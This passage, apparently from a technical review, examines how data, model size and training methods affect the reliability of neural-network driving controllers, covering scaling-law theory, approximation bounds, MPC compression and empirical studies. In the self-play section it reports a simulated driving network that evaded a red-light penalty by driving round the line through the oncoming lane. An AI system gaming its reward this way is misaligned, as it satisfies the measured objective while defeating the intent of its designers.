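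Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied a richer kind of shared structure. They generated artificial data with a layered grammar, in which a label expands into a few symbols, each of those into smaller ones, and so on. They gave the rules in one layer Zipf frequencies. They predicted that when a network has to work out the label from the whole input, the error eventually falls as D^(−a/(1+a)), exactly as in Hutter's model, but the layers delay this power law until the network has a great deal of data. Trained networks matched these predictions closely.

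When the network had to predict the next symbol in a sequence instead, the layered structure determined the exponent, and the value of a affected only the details of the curve. Choosing between braking and driving on from a whole camera image seems closer to the labelling task. If so, generalisation alone wouldn't reduce the data needed for each extra nine of reliability, as long as new rare parts kept turning up.

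*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) builds on Feldman's work and suggests that a network can combine memorised rare examples to handle combinations it has never seen. That would help with a scene containing two rare vehicles that each need their usual response. It would help less with Koopman's road worker, because the network has to learn how the familiar parts relate as a separate case.

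### Cases that share parameters

The parameter estimate assumes that each case needs its own fixed share of the network. However, networks can store features in overlapping form, called superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied this with a small network trained to compress many features into m numbers, where m is the network's width, and then reconstruct them. When the network was trained so that features barely overlapped, it kept the most common ones and dropped the rest. With Zipf frequencies, the loss (the average squared error) then fell roughly as m^(−a), as in the rare-case model.

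When the features overlapped heavily, the network kept all of them, with some interference between each pair, and the loss fell as 1/m across a wide range of frequency distributions. Cutting the loss tenfold therefore took ten times the width. A layer that connects m numbers to m numbers has m² weights, so at a fixed depth this takes about 100 times the parameters. That is the same factor as before for a = 0.5, but for a = 0.1 the factor falls from 10 billion to 100.

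Overlap doesn't reduce the data the network needs to learn the cases. It replaces complete failure on some cases with a small error on every case. A steering command can tolerate some error, but nobody can convert the loss into a rate of dangerous commands without knowing how much error is tolerable.

Liu and colleagues found a similar relation in four families of language models, where the fitted exponent for width was 0.91. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that this match doesn't show that interference causes the trend throughout the network.

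The network's architecture may also matter. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the model of Michaud and colleagues so that tasks can differ in how many parameters and examples they need. In the extended model, an architecture that can express more kinds of computation scales better. A scaling exponent measured on one type of network may therefore underestimate how well a more expressive one scales.

### One cautious action for many cases

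A car doesn't need to have learned the right response to a case if it can recognise the case as unfamiliar and stop safely. If it recognises 90% of the cases it hasn't learned as unfamiliar, and stopping is safe in all of them, dangerous errors fall tenfold. In the example with a = 0.5, the same reduction would otherwise have required 100 times the parameters and 1,000 times the data.

The next nine of reliability still takes the same multiple of data and parameters, though, because stopping multiplies the error by a constant and leaves the exponent unchanged. Stopping also makes the car less useful. If the car hasn't learned 1% of scenes, it stops in about one scene in 110, even with no false alarms, so engineers would still have to teach it many more cases before people would want to ride in it.

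Caution reduces the data and parameters needed for every later nine of reliability only if it works better on rarer cases. Suppose the share of each case's occurrences that stopping fails to make safe falls as n^(−0.5), where n is the case's rank. The dangerous part of the tail then shrinks as 1/n instead of n^(−0.5), and each nine requires 10 times the parameters and about 32 times the data. Caution could also work worse on rarer cases, since stopping is dangerous on a motorway and some rare scenes look ordinary. The dog on a leash that Koopman could not see is encouraging because slowing down worked before he understood the scene.

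### Collecting rare cases on purpose

The figure of 1,000 times the data assumes that each case appears in the training data as often as it does in ordinary driving. Engineers can instead stage rare scenes on a test track, simulate them or search recordings for them. If they supply ten examples of every case, the number of training examples is ten times the number of cases. Another nine of reliability then requires 100 times the data instead of 1,000, the same multiple as for parameters.

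| Error per scene | Training scenes from ordinary driving | Training scenes with ten of each case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12,000 | 590 |
| 1% | 12 million | 59,000 |
| 0.1% | 12 billion | 5.9 million |

Changing the mix of training data is probably the most useful departure from the model, since engineers control what they train on. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves*, a 2025 blog post whose author describes the view as uncertain, argues that scaling laws are mainly a property of the dataset and only secondarily of the network. If this is right, changing the mix can change the exponent itself. Engineers can also rank cases by harm instead of frequency, and so teach the network about a child running into the road long before a more common but harmless oddity.

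A training set with extra rare cases no longer reflects how often things happen, so a network trained on it may brake for dangers that are rarely present. Engineers can correct for this by giving common scenes more weight. Simulated scenes bring back the sim-to-real gap, and a simulator produces only the kinds of event that its designers included or that follow from its rules.

The main obstacle is that nobody can stage a case they don't know about. In the example, the last case needed for an error of 0.1% occurs once in 1.2 billion scenes, so a fleet has to pass through about that many to find it. Each further nine of reliability still multiplies the number of scenes to search by 1,000. Searching takes much less work per scene than training, because ordinary cars with human drivers can do it and most of the recordings need no labels. But a person or program has to notice that a scene is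 new, and the list of rare cases keeps growing as new vehicles and road layouts appear.

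## Theory: how many parameters a control law needs

The rare-case model assumes that each case takes up a fixed share of a network's parameters. Approximation theory doesn't need that assumption. It treats the controller as a single function from measurements to commands and gives the network size needed to approximate that function within a given error. This error is the largest gap between the network's command and the correct one, for example in degrees of steering, so cutting it tenfold is not the same as cutting the failure rate tenfold.

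### Accuracy and the number of inputs

The standard result concerns ReLU networks, in which each artificial neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. Scale the d inputs to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that the function has smoothness s, meaning roughly that its first s derivatives exist and are no larger than 1. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, proved that a network can then match the function to within ε everywhere with about

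c ε^(−d/s) ln(1/ε)

parameters, where c depends on d and s.

The exponent comes from dividing the input space into a grid. Cutting each input's range into m intervals makes m^d cells, and a simple polynomial fitted within one cell is off by about m^(−s). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about ε^(−1/s) intervals per input and ε^(−d/s) cells in all.

A lane keeper might have four inputs: offset, heading, speed and road curvature. A drone controller might have 12, with three numbers each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. If we ignore the logarithm, cutting the largest error tenfold multiplies the number of parameters needed as follows.

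| Smoothness s | 4 inputs | 12 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 10,000 | × 10¹² |
| 2 | × 100 | × 1 million |
| 4 | × 10 | × 1,000 |

Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. It describes a worst case, in which one network design must be able to represent every function of the given smoothness, so it supports the critics less strongly than it appears to. Even in this case, very deep networks can need fewer parameters. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) quotes a later result by Yarotsky that halves the exponent for s = 1, which reduces the factor for 12 inputs from 10¹² to 10⁶.

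An engineer needs to represent only one control law, and for single functions Yarotsky proved a much weaker lower bound. With 12 inputs and s = 1, there is some function for which the number of neurons must grow at least about 22-fold for each tenfold cut in error. Many other functions need far fewer neurons.

### Laws with simple parts

A function can escape the curse if it combines simpler functions that each take few inputs. Suppose a law with 12 inputs combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one output remains, using 11 functions of two inputs each. At s = 1, a tenfold cut in error then takes about 100 times the parameters instead of 10¹² times. Errors in the early functions pass through the later ones, but they grow by at most a constant factor if no function has a steep slope. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) puts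 the general requirement at about dε^(−2) parameters for a deep network whose layout matches the function, and ε^(−d) for a network with a single hidden layer.

Some parts of a control law need even fewer parameters. Yarotsky built a network that squares a number by adding up sawtooth-shaped corrections, each of which cuts the error fourfold. Each tenfold cut in error therefore adds a fixed number of neurons rather than multiplying their number. Multiplication takes few additional neurons, because xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²). A steering law that multiplies the road's curvature by the square of the car's speed therefore needs few parameters even at very high accuracy.

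It is less clear how many real tasks have this form. *Position* argues that deep networks can approximate any efficiently computable function with a size that grows only polynomially in d and 1/ε. That covers conventional control laws that run quickly enough to use. The argument is less helpful for camera images, because nobody can write down an efficient program that recognises every road worker. Poggio and colleagues (2016) conceded in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* that they had no rigorous argument for why practical problems should have the required structure.

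### Predictive control as a patchwork

Model predictive control (MPC) normally solves an optimisation problem at every step. If the plant and constraints are linear and the objective is quadratic, engineers can instead solve the problem in advance for every possible state, which is called explicit MPC. The resulting control law divides the possible states into regions. Within each region, the command is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each state variable, and the formula changes where a different set of constraints limits the plan. At run time, the controller only has to find the region that contains the current state and apply its formula.

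The difficulty is that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the planning horizon and the number of constraints. For example, a motor's force can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between at each step of the plan, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations over ten steps. Most of these never occur in an optimal plan. Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, calculated the exact law for what amounts to a block pushed along a line, with a ten-step horizon and limits on position and speed as well as force, and found that it had 115 regions.

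Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, tried to replace the table of regions with a small network. The system they controlled was a pair of masses joined by springs between two walls, with four state variables (the position and speed of each mass) and one adjustable force. With a seven-step horizon, the exact law had 2,317 regions and its table took up 691.9 kilobytes. They trained a network with six layers of six neurons on 25,952 commands from the exact law. The network had 247 parameters and took up 1.93 kilobytes, about 1/360 as much as the table. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the network took 1.5% longer on average than the exact law to bring the masses to rest. A slightly larger network with all its neurons in one layer took 12.5% longer.

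Depth helps because each layer can fold the space of inputs, so that a kink made by a later layer appears in every fold. According to the bound that Karg and Lucia use, adding a layer to a network with two inputs and ten neurons per layer adds 110 parameters and multiplies the number of linear pieces it can form by at least 25. But the folds repeat a pattern, so the formulas for the pieces can't all be set independently. The network can compress a control law only if the pieces are related, as when they solve the same optimisation problem. The ACAS Xu networks, which replace a large table of collision-avoidance advice for drones, rely on the same kind of regularity.

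Karg and Lucia also proved that a ReLU network of finite size can represent any explicit MPC law exactly. Their construction splits the law for each command into two convex piecewise-affine functions and uses one layer for each piece of each function. The network therefore grows with the number of pieces, and the theorem doesn't explain why 247 parameters were enough. It shows that the power law for accuracy eventually stops holding for these controllers, because a large enough network can represent the control law with no approximation error.

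The small network had much weaker guarantees than the exact law. Clipping its output kept the force within its limits, but nothing guaranteed that position and speed would stay within theirs. Karg and Lucia described a correction step that could guarantee this, but tested the network without it. They used simulated runs to identify a set of starting states that appeared safe, then checked the set with new runs, none of which broke a limit. They concluded, with more than 99.9% confidence, that at least 98.5% of runs starting in the set would stay within the limits.

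That is less than 99% per run, although the missing 1.5% is due to the number of runs, not observed failures. The set contained only 70.5% of the starting states from which the exact law was safe. They did not try to prove stability, and they recommended a fallback controller for safety-critical uses.

### How accurate the copy must be

A network that copies MPC can be safe without copying it exactly. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) treat the network's error as a disturbance, like a gust of wind. They design an MPC law that stays safe under any disturbance up to a chosen size, then train a network to copy it. If the network's error stays below that size, the MPC law's safety guarantee also holds for the network.

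The tolerance depends on the plant and on the margins in the original law, and it doesn't shrink as the target failure rate falls. Once the network's error is below the tolerance at every state, adding parameters to reduce the error further prevents no more violations and so doesn't improve reliability. The remaining failures have other causes, such as a faulty sensor or a poor model of the plant. For controllers of this type, the critics' claim about parameters is therefore wrong once the network is large enough to meet the tolerance.

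Li and You proved a theorem that gives a width and depth sufficient for a network to inherit the guarantees of MPC for a linear plant. For the block on a line, where commands range from −1 to 1, the tolerance for error in the command was about 0.008, and one network that satisfied the theorem had about 10¹⁵ parameters. They then trained a network with 177 parameters and used a computer to prove that its command was never more than about 0.0009 from the exact law.

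They also tested a chain of masses with 12 state variables. For this system, the theorem's network would have a width times depth of more than 10³³, yet networks with 77,187 parameters brought the masses almost to rest from all 40 starting states in simulation. No proof covers these networks, but the two examples suggest worst-case formulas are a very poor guide to the size a real controller needs.

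### Responses with nothing in common

The savings depend on the responses being related, and the responses to edge cases may not be. Knowing how to treat a road worker's portable sign doesn't help a car respond to a dog on a leash. To represent N unrelated responses, a network has to store each one.

*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves that about √N parameters are enough to store the answers to any N reasonably well-separated examples. That is about 1,000 parameters for a million examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. But a million unrelated yes-or-no answers contain a million bits of information, so each parameter would need about 1,000 bits of precision. With ordinary 32-bit parameters, the network needs at least 31,250 parameters, and this minimum grows in proportion to N.

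A controller should also give the same answer when its sensors are slightly off. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) constructs networks that keep the answer constant throughout a ball around each of N examples with d inputs. For large balls, these networks use about Nd²ρ⁴ parameters, where ρ is the ball's radius divided by the largest radius at which balls with different answers don't overlap. The number again grows in proportion to N, so the rare-case model's assumption of a fixed share of parameters per case is reasonable for unrelated cases. But it is much too pessimistic for a control law like the one Karg and Lucia compressed.

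### The law of robustness

Smoothness has a separate drawback when the training data are noisy. The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the network's output and the change in input that caused it. For the lane keeper's position input, L is about 0.6 degrees of steering per metre.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied networks with p parameters that fit n examples with d inputs each. They proved that if a network fits the examples more closely than the noise in the answers should allow, then with high probability

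L ≥ about √(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the network fits. About n parameters are enough to fit the examples at all, but then L is at least about √d. Keeping L near 1 takes about nd parameters.

The theorem has three main assumptions.

- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of them is nearly always close to its average. High-dimensional bell curves have this property. The theorem also allows inputs drawn from a mixture of distributions that each have it, even if the mixture as a whole doesn't.
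- The answers contain some noise that the inputs can't predict, such as two people steering slightly differently through the same bend.

The proof is easiest to follow for random answers of +1 or −1. Isoperimetry makes it hard for a smooth function to take both values often, so the chance that a given function fits all n answers is at most about e^(−nd/L²). Small changes in the parameters barely change the function, so a network with p parameters can produce only about e^p meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above. The bound is close to the best possible, since a function that stores every example and puts a smooth bump around each one needs only n(d + 1) parameters.

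Suppose engineers train a camera-based lane keeper on a million frames that vary in only about 100 independent ways. The network would need about a million parameters to fit the drivers' steering angles, and about 100 million to fit them smoothly. With only a million parameters, its steepest slope would be at least about ten times that of the smooth fit, in the theorem's units.

The effective dimension, or the number of independent ways the data can vary, is the weakest part of such estimates. For a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Bubeck and Sellke put it between 15 and 150, and so predict that a smooth fit needs one million to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, networks became resistant to small image changes at between 200,000 and three million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

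The factor of d also depends on the assumption about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that the factor remains for inputs with more frequent extreme values, provided the network isn't too large relative to the dataset. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption completely, and the corresponding bound no longer contains d. Nobody has established which version applies to road images.

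Bubeck and Sellke's law doesn't apply to a network that copies MPC, because the original controller's outputs contain no noise. It matters more for networks that imitate people. Bubeck and Sellke point out that engineers could avoid needing the extra parameters by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. That may work for common scenes, but a network whose training stops early probably hasn't learned cases it saw only once, and Feldman showed that some of those will appear again.

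### Why smoothness matters to a controller

A steep network turns small sensor errors into large steering errors. Zhou and Sun's tests of Apollo illustrate a similar effect in an obstacle detector. In closed loop, a steep control law can also make the car swing from side to side. Bubeck and Sellke note that a network can fit its examples with an extremely low average slope and still be steep somewhere. The steep region may be very small, so ordinary tests could easily miss it.

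Smoothness also determines how much data a safety guarantee requires. Alsmeier and colleagues bound the network's error at any state by

(L of the original law + L of the network) × distance to the nearest training example + error at that example,

provided the original law has no jump in between. Suppose the lane keeper can tolerate an error of 0.1 degrees and its error on the training examples is at most 0.02. If the network's L is 1 degree per metre, every position must lie within 5 centimetres of an example. If L is 10, the distance falls to about 7.5 millimetres. With four inputs that all behave this way, the steeper network needs about 1,900 times as many examples.

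Covering the states takes many training points, even for a smooth law. *Data-driven learning of feedback maps for explicit robust predictive control* (2025) used 735,105 for a law with four inputs. At the same density, 12 inputs would require that number cubed, or about 4 × 10¹⁷.

Some good control laws are discontinuous. A car can often pass an obstacle safely on either side, so the best command may jump from left to right as the car's position changes. A ReLU network's output can't jump, so for some positions in between it must steer straight ahead. Adding parameters can narrow this band of positions but can't remove it, and forcing the network to be smoother widens it.

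### Whether training finds the network

These results all concern which networks exist, but training may not produce them. Alsmeier and colleagues note that their existence result doesn't imply that training will converge or that the network will work beyond its training data. Li and You's theory doesn't cover the general problem of training an accurate enough network. The law of robustness gives a size below which a smooth fit is impossible, but not a size at which training will produce one. Peter cites work on one simple type of network that stays oversensitive however many parameters it has.

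The usual training objective is part of the problem. Karg and Lucia minimised the average squared error, whereas a guarantee depends on the largest error. If a lane keeper errs by 0.01 degrees almost everywhere and by 5 degrees in one state in a million, its root-mean-square error is only 0.011 degrees. Li and You trained their 177-parameter network to reduce the largest error, but still needed a separate proof that it had worked.

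Their proof depended on comparing the network with an exact control law at every state. A network that drives from camera images has no such law to copy. It might have more than enough parameters to represent the right response to a portable stop sign, but if its training recordings contain no portable stop signs, the training error is the same whether it learns that response or not.

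## Experiments on data, model size and driving errors

Several companies have each trained a single network design on increasingly large collections of human driving and recorded how its errors fell. Most used an open-loop test, which measures how far the network's planned path lies from the path the human driver took. A few also had their networks drive a simulated car, with less consistent results.

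### Distance from the human driver's path

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a network on ten datasets, each twice as large as the one before, from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. The network receives an image from a forward camera, the car's speed and acceleration, and the next manoeuvre on the route, and outputs one path for the next three seconds. The error is the distance between the end of that path and the place the human driver reached. With all 8,192 hours, the error averaged 0.91 metres.

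The team rescaled the errors so that the largest equalled 1, and fitted this curve:

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396).

The first term is the error floor. At 8,192 hours the second term has shrunk to 0.038, and the total is 0.581. Unlimited data would remove only that 0.038, so more driving data could improve this network by at most about 6.6%. Naumann and colleagues estimated how much more data smaller gains would require.

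| Improvement on the 8,192-hour error | Extra hours of driving |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 |
| 3% | 29,000 |
| 5% | 273,000 |

By the same curve, a 6% improvement would take more than 3 million hours. These figures are probably optimistic, because a curve fitted to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

These data requirements apply to one network, not to driving in general. A version with a larger image-processing part, which had 31.5 million parameters in total instead of 18.4 million, matched the original's best result with about 3,000 hours of data, or 63% less. Some of the error that more data can't remove is also probably harmless, because two careful drivers brake at slightly different moments and a network can't determine which of them made the recording.

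Two other groups fitted curves without a floor. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used up to 4 million recordings, about 30,000 hours, from a project with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *DriveGPT*, used up to 120 million short recordings at the self-driving company Cruise and measured the network's loss, which is low when the network gives a high probability to the driver's next movement.

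| Study | What fell | Scaling exponent for data | Data for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | Distance after three seconds, above the floor | 0.396 | × 335 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Average distance along the path | 0.188 | × 210,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | Loss | 0.102 | × 6 billion |

The last column applies the formula for adding a nine and extrapolates far beyond the data. Zheng and colleagues increased their data 400-fold, and their fitted error fell by about two thirds. Because the loss is a logarithm, a tenfold cut in loss is also not the same as a tenfold cut in wrong moves. Huang and colleagues projected more modestly that a 10% lower loss would take 350 million more recordings and a 20% lower loss about 1.4 billion more.

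All three exponents are well below 1, so the critics are right that cutting average error tenfold takes far more than ten times the data. In Michaud and colleagues' rare-case model, an exponent of 0.396 would correspond to a = 0.66, a slightly thinner tail than the worked example's a = 0.5. But error in that model means failures, and a path that ends 0.9 metres from the human driver's is usually not one.

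### Which recordings help

Lane keeping made up 91.8% of NVIDIA's data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%, so the average error mostly reflects lane keeping, the easiest task. With all the data, the network's path ended 0.88 metres from the human's in lane keeping, 1.54 metres in lane changes and 1.73 metres in turns. The error also fell more slowly in lane changes, with an exponent of 0.348 against 0.413 for lane keeping. Adding two side cameras left the overall error about the same but reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4–5%.

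Zheng and colleagues tried to improve the network's performance on rare manoeuvres directly. They sorted their recordings into 23 types, picked two on which the network did badly, and added more recordings of those two while keeping the total at 2 million. Doubling a type's recordings cut the network's error on it by 10–17%, and quadrupling them cut it by 23–33%. These gains imply exponents between about 0.15 and 0.29, roughly similar to the 0.188 for the whole dataset. Targeting a rare type requires much less new data, because doubling it takes only hundreds or thousands of extra recordings, rather than the millions needed to double the dataset.

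*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a procedure. The method divides the available recordings into groups, fits a separate scaling curve to each, and repeatedly adds data from the group with the largest predicted gain. It beat other data selection methods on a score that combines several driving rules, while using up to 80% less data.

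Repetitive recordings may also explain why some networks gain so little from ordinary data. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of networks that detect objects around the car, did not find the strong scaling seen in language models. It attributes this to repetitive driving data and errors in software-generated labels. Both studies support the theoretical argument that engineers can make reliability easier to achieve by changing the mix of data, at least for rare situations they already know about.

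### How large the network should be

In the largest study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) trained 84 networks with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of human driving. The networks receive the lanes, the traffic lights and the last five seconds of nearby road users' movement, all detected by other software, rather than camera images. From this, they predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds.

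A fixed amount of training computation can pay for a large network that trains on few examples or a small one that trains on many. For each of seven budgets, the team trained networks of different sizes and found the size with the lowest loss. If C is the computation, the best number of parameters N and of training examples D grew as

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44.

With ten times the computation, it is therefore best to make the network about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The two powers describe how to divide computation between network size and data, not how quickly error falls, so nobody can use them to calculate how much computation another nine of reliability would take, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%.

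Waymo's results conflict with the rare-case model, in which the data has to grow faster than the network. In Waymo's experiments, the network had to grow faster than the data. This may be because the average loss depends mainly on common driving and very little on rare cases.

At the same budget, though, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it trained on far more data relative to its size. Other results also suggest that a lack of data limits driving networks before a lack of parameters does. Huang and colleagues tested networks of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With 21 million recordings, size barely affected the loss, and with 120 million recordings, the loss stopped improving at around 100 million parameters. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), which also studied motion prediction, reports that beyond a certain size, doubling the parameters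 improved accuracy by only 2% and the network began to overfit.

### Failures in a simulated car

Baniodeh and colleagues then tested whether the networks with lower loss drove better. They briefly retrained each one to plan a single car's movement along a given route, and let it drive in 30-second simulated scenarios. Ten times a second, the network generated 128 possible plans, and the software followed the one that scored highest for closeness to all the others, with a bonus for progress.

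A scenario counted as a failure if the car did any of three things:

- got much further along the route than the human driver had
- got much less far than the human driver had
- caused a collision.

As training computation increased, the number of failures fell as a power law towards a constant. This is the best published evidence that scale improves closed-loop driving, but waiting too long at a junction counts as a failure just as hitting a cyclist does. The team also chose scenarios that were interesting and varied, so the share that failed is not a failure rate for ordinary driving.

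The budgets spanned little more than a factor of 100, which the team considers too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving measures. A parabola fitted the open-loop distances better. The team also doesn't know what the constant represents. It may be a true limit on how predictable traffic is, but they more strongly suspect the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the sparse description of each scene. Waymo's own summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, is more confident, saying that developers can begin to "know with certainty" that better and larger datasets and models will improve performance.

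NVIDIA's closed-loop test gave a different result. Naumann and colleagues tested their networks in a realistic simulator, on two stretches of highway with little traffic. The average distance driven before the car left the drivable area rose with the amount of training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 kilometre, even though the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 1 kilometre in 33 seconds. Larger planning modules did not help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's.

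Zheng and colleagues tested their networks in 100 scenes reconstructed from recordings. The navigation and efficiency scores rose steadily with more data. The safety score rose quickly at first, but more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. The total score did not follow a power law.

### Why the closed-loop results disagree

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo, who changed only the scale, suggest that earlier researchers found no link between open-loop and closed-loop performance because they compared networks of different designs. That may well be true of the papers the Waymo team cites, but it doesn't explain NVIDIA's plateau, because Naumann and colleagues also kept the design fixed while they increased the data.

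The difference in input is a more likely cause. Waymo's networks received lists of objects in both training and simulation, whereas NVIDIA's learned from real camera images and then drove in simulation using rendered ones. If the rendered images caused the network's errors, training on more real driving would not necessarily help. The failed attempt to make the real and rendered images more alike is only weak evidence against this explanation, because it may not have removed the differences that mattered.

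The networks also differed in how they chose a path. NVIDIA's produced a single path, and a network trained this way tends to average the good options. If some human drivers pass a parked van on the left and others wait behind it, the average may run into the van. Waymo's network generated many distinct plans and then picked one. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in closed loop and found that planners that generate several plans gained more from additional data. This difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an almost empty highway offers few such choices.

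Holtz and colleagues also measured how poorly open-loop error predicts success. Their network turns camera images into a map of 100 by 100 cells around the car, and a planner uses this map to work out the path. They suspected that the planner was relying on memorised landmarks far from the road, so they hid the edges of the map and merged its cells. They ran each version on 220 short simulated routes.

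| Map given to the planner | Average path error | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 cells | 1.45 m | 36% |
| 50 × 30 cells | 1.43 m | 48% |
| 25 × 15 cells | 1.43 m | 57% |

The last two versions have the same average open-loop error, but one succeeds on 9 more routes in every 100. Engineers comparing them only by that error would have had no reason to choose the better one.

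### Compounding error

A network that imitates human drivers trains on the situations those drivers get into. Once it controls the car, its small errors lead to slightly different situations, where it has less training data and so makes larger errors. Researchers call the change in situations covariate shift and the resulting growth in errors compounding error.

A simple worst case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while the car is in familiar situations, and that after the first mistake it never recovers and errs at every later step. A mistake at step t of T then causes T − t more. Adding these up gives an expected total of about

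εT²/2,

compared with εT if the car recovers at once. With ten commands a second for 30 seconds, T is 300. If ε is one in 10,000, the expected number of mistakes is 4.5 in the worst case and 0.03 with immediate recovery.

*GPD-1* (2024) reports that the accumulated error of a network that predicts traffic step by step rose roughly with the square of the number of steps. This is only weak evidence that errors compound, because a constant error in acceleration would also produce a position error that grows with the square of time.

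Under the formula, halving ε still halves the expected number of mistakes, so the formula alone doesn't predict a plateau like NVIDIA's. A plateau is easier to explain if the car leaves the road through ordinary drift rather than rare mistakes. Good drivers seldom leave the middle of the lane, so a network learns little about returning to it from thousands more hours of their driving. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to covariate shift, and recommend adding examples of a car returning to the middle of its lane.

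One way to collect such examples is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The network drives, an expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the network trains on those corrections. The process then repeats. This way, the network learns from its own mistakes as well as from the expert's good driving.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, used another network as the expert. The expert knew the exact position of everything in a simple simulator, while the student saw only images that showed cars and pedestrians as boxes. After training, the team adapted the student's image processing to real camera data. In a photorealistic simulator, one planner design scored 20.7 when trained on human paths and 33.2 when trained this way. A stronger design improved only from 35.7 to 38.5, and the best student completed only half of its route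 on average. More simulated experience kept improving the results, but these controllers are a long way from the reliability a real car needs.

### Learning to drive against copies of itself

Rowe and colleagues' teacher learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of one network control all the road users in a simulator. The surrounding traffic improves as the network does. The method needs no recordings of human driving, and training includes the consequences of the network's errors from the start.

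In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a network of 6 million parameters this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving. Training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors and cost less than $8,000, based on the team's figure of under $5 per million kilometres. The network received rewards for reaching its destination and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh movements. The weights on these varied between simulated drivers, so some drove cautiously and others aggressively.

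To deal with the shortage of rare cases, the training software also estimated how much the network could learn from each moment of driving and discarded up to 80% of them, mostly uneventful ones. Some skills still appeared only late in training. In one test, several lanes had to merge into one to pass an accident. After about 3 million kilometres of training, cars in the far lane sometimes managed to merge, and after 90 million all of them did so reliably.

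In the final test, the simulated cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, which is about 6.5 incidents per million hours. For comparison, the team quotes a figure of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for Americans. However, the test was much easier than driving on a real road. The team reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movement, let the network issue commands more often, and set every driver to put safety first. The other drivers were all copies of the same network, so they probably behaved in ways it could handle.

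The team also tested the network in unfamiliar traffic, running it in 44,097 short scenarios based on Waymo's recordings, with simpler software controlling the other cars. It was involved in 187 collisions, five of which the team judged to be avoidable and its fault. Scenarios in this kind of test last 8 to 14 seconds, so those five came in roughly 100 to 170 hours of driving, or one every 20 to 34 hours. Recorded scenarios include more merges and difficult turns than average driving does, and faulty detections contributed to some of the five, but the network's record still depended heavily on who else was on the road.

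Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce the method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. On one set of simulated test routes, their two networks scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Apple's. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and had far less experience, so the result doesn't refute the original, but it shows how sensitive self-play is to the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the car's own lane and penalised cars for crossing it. One network learned to drive round the end of the line, through the oncoming lane. It also ignored stop lines, which it had received no reward for obeying, and hiding them changed its behaviour in only one of 63 scenarios.

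It isn't yet clear how much of the benefit comes from self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among recorded and rule-following traffic, and found no consistent advantage for self-play. Training in closed loop may matter more than training against copies of the same network. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also note that all their driving took place in simulation and largely left out perception. A network given an exact list of nearby road users doesn't have to detect them, even when one is a child behind a parked car.

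### From average error to dangerous failures

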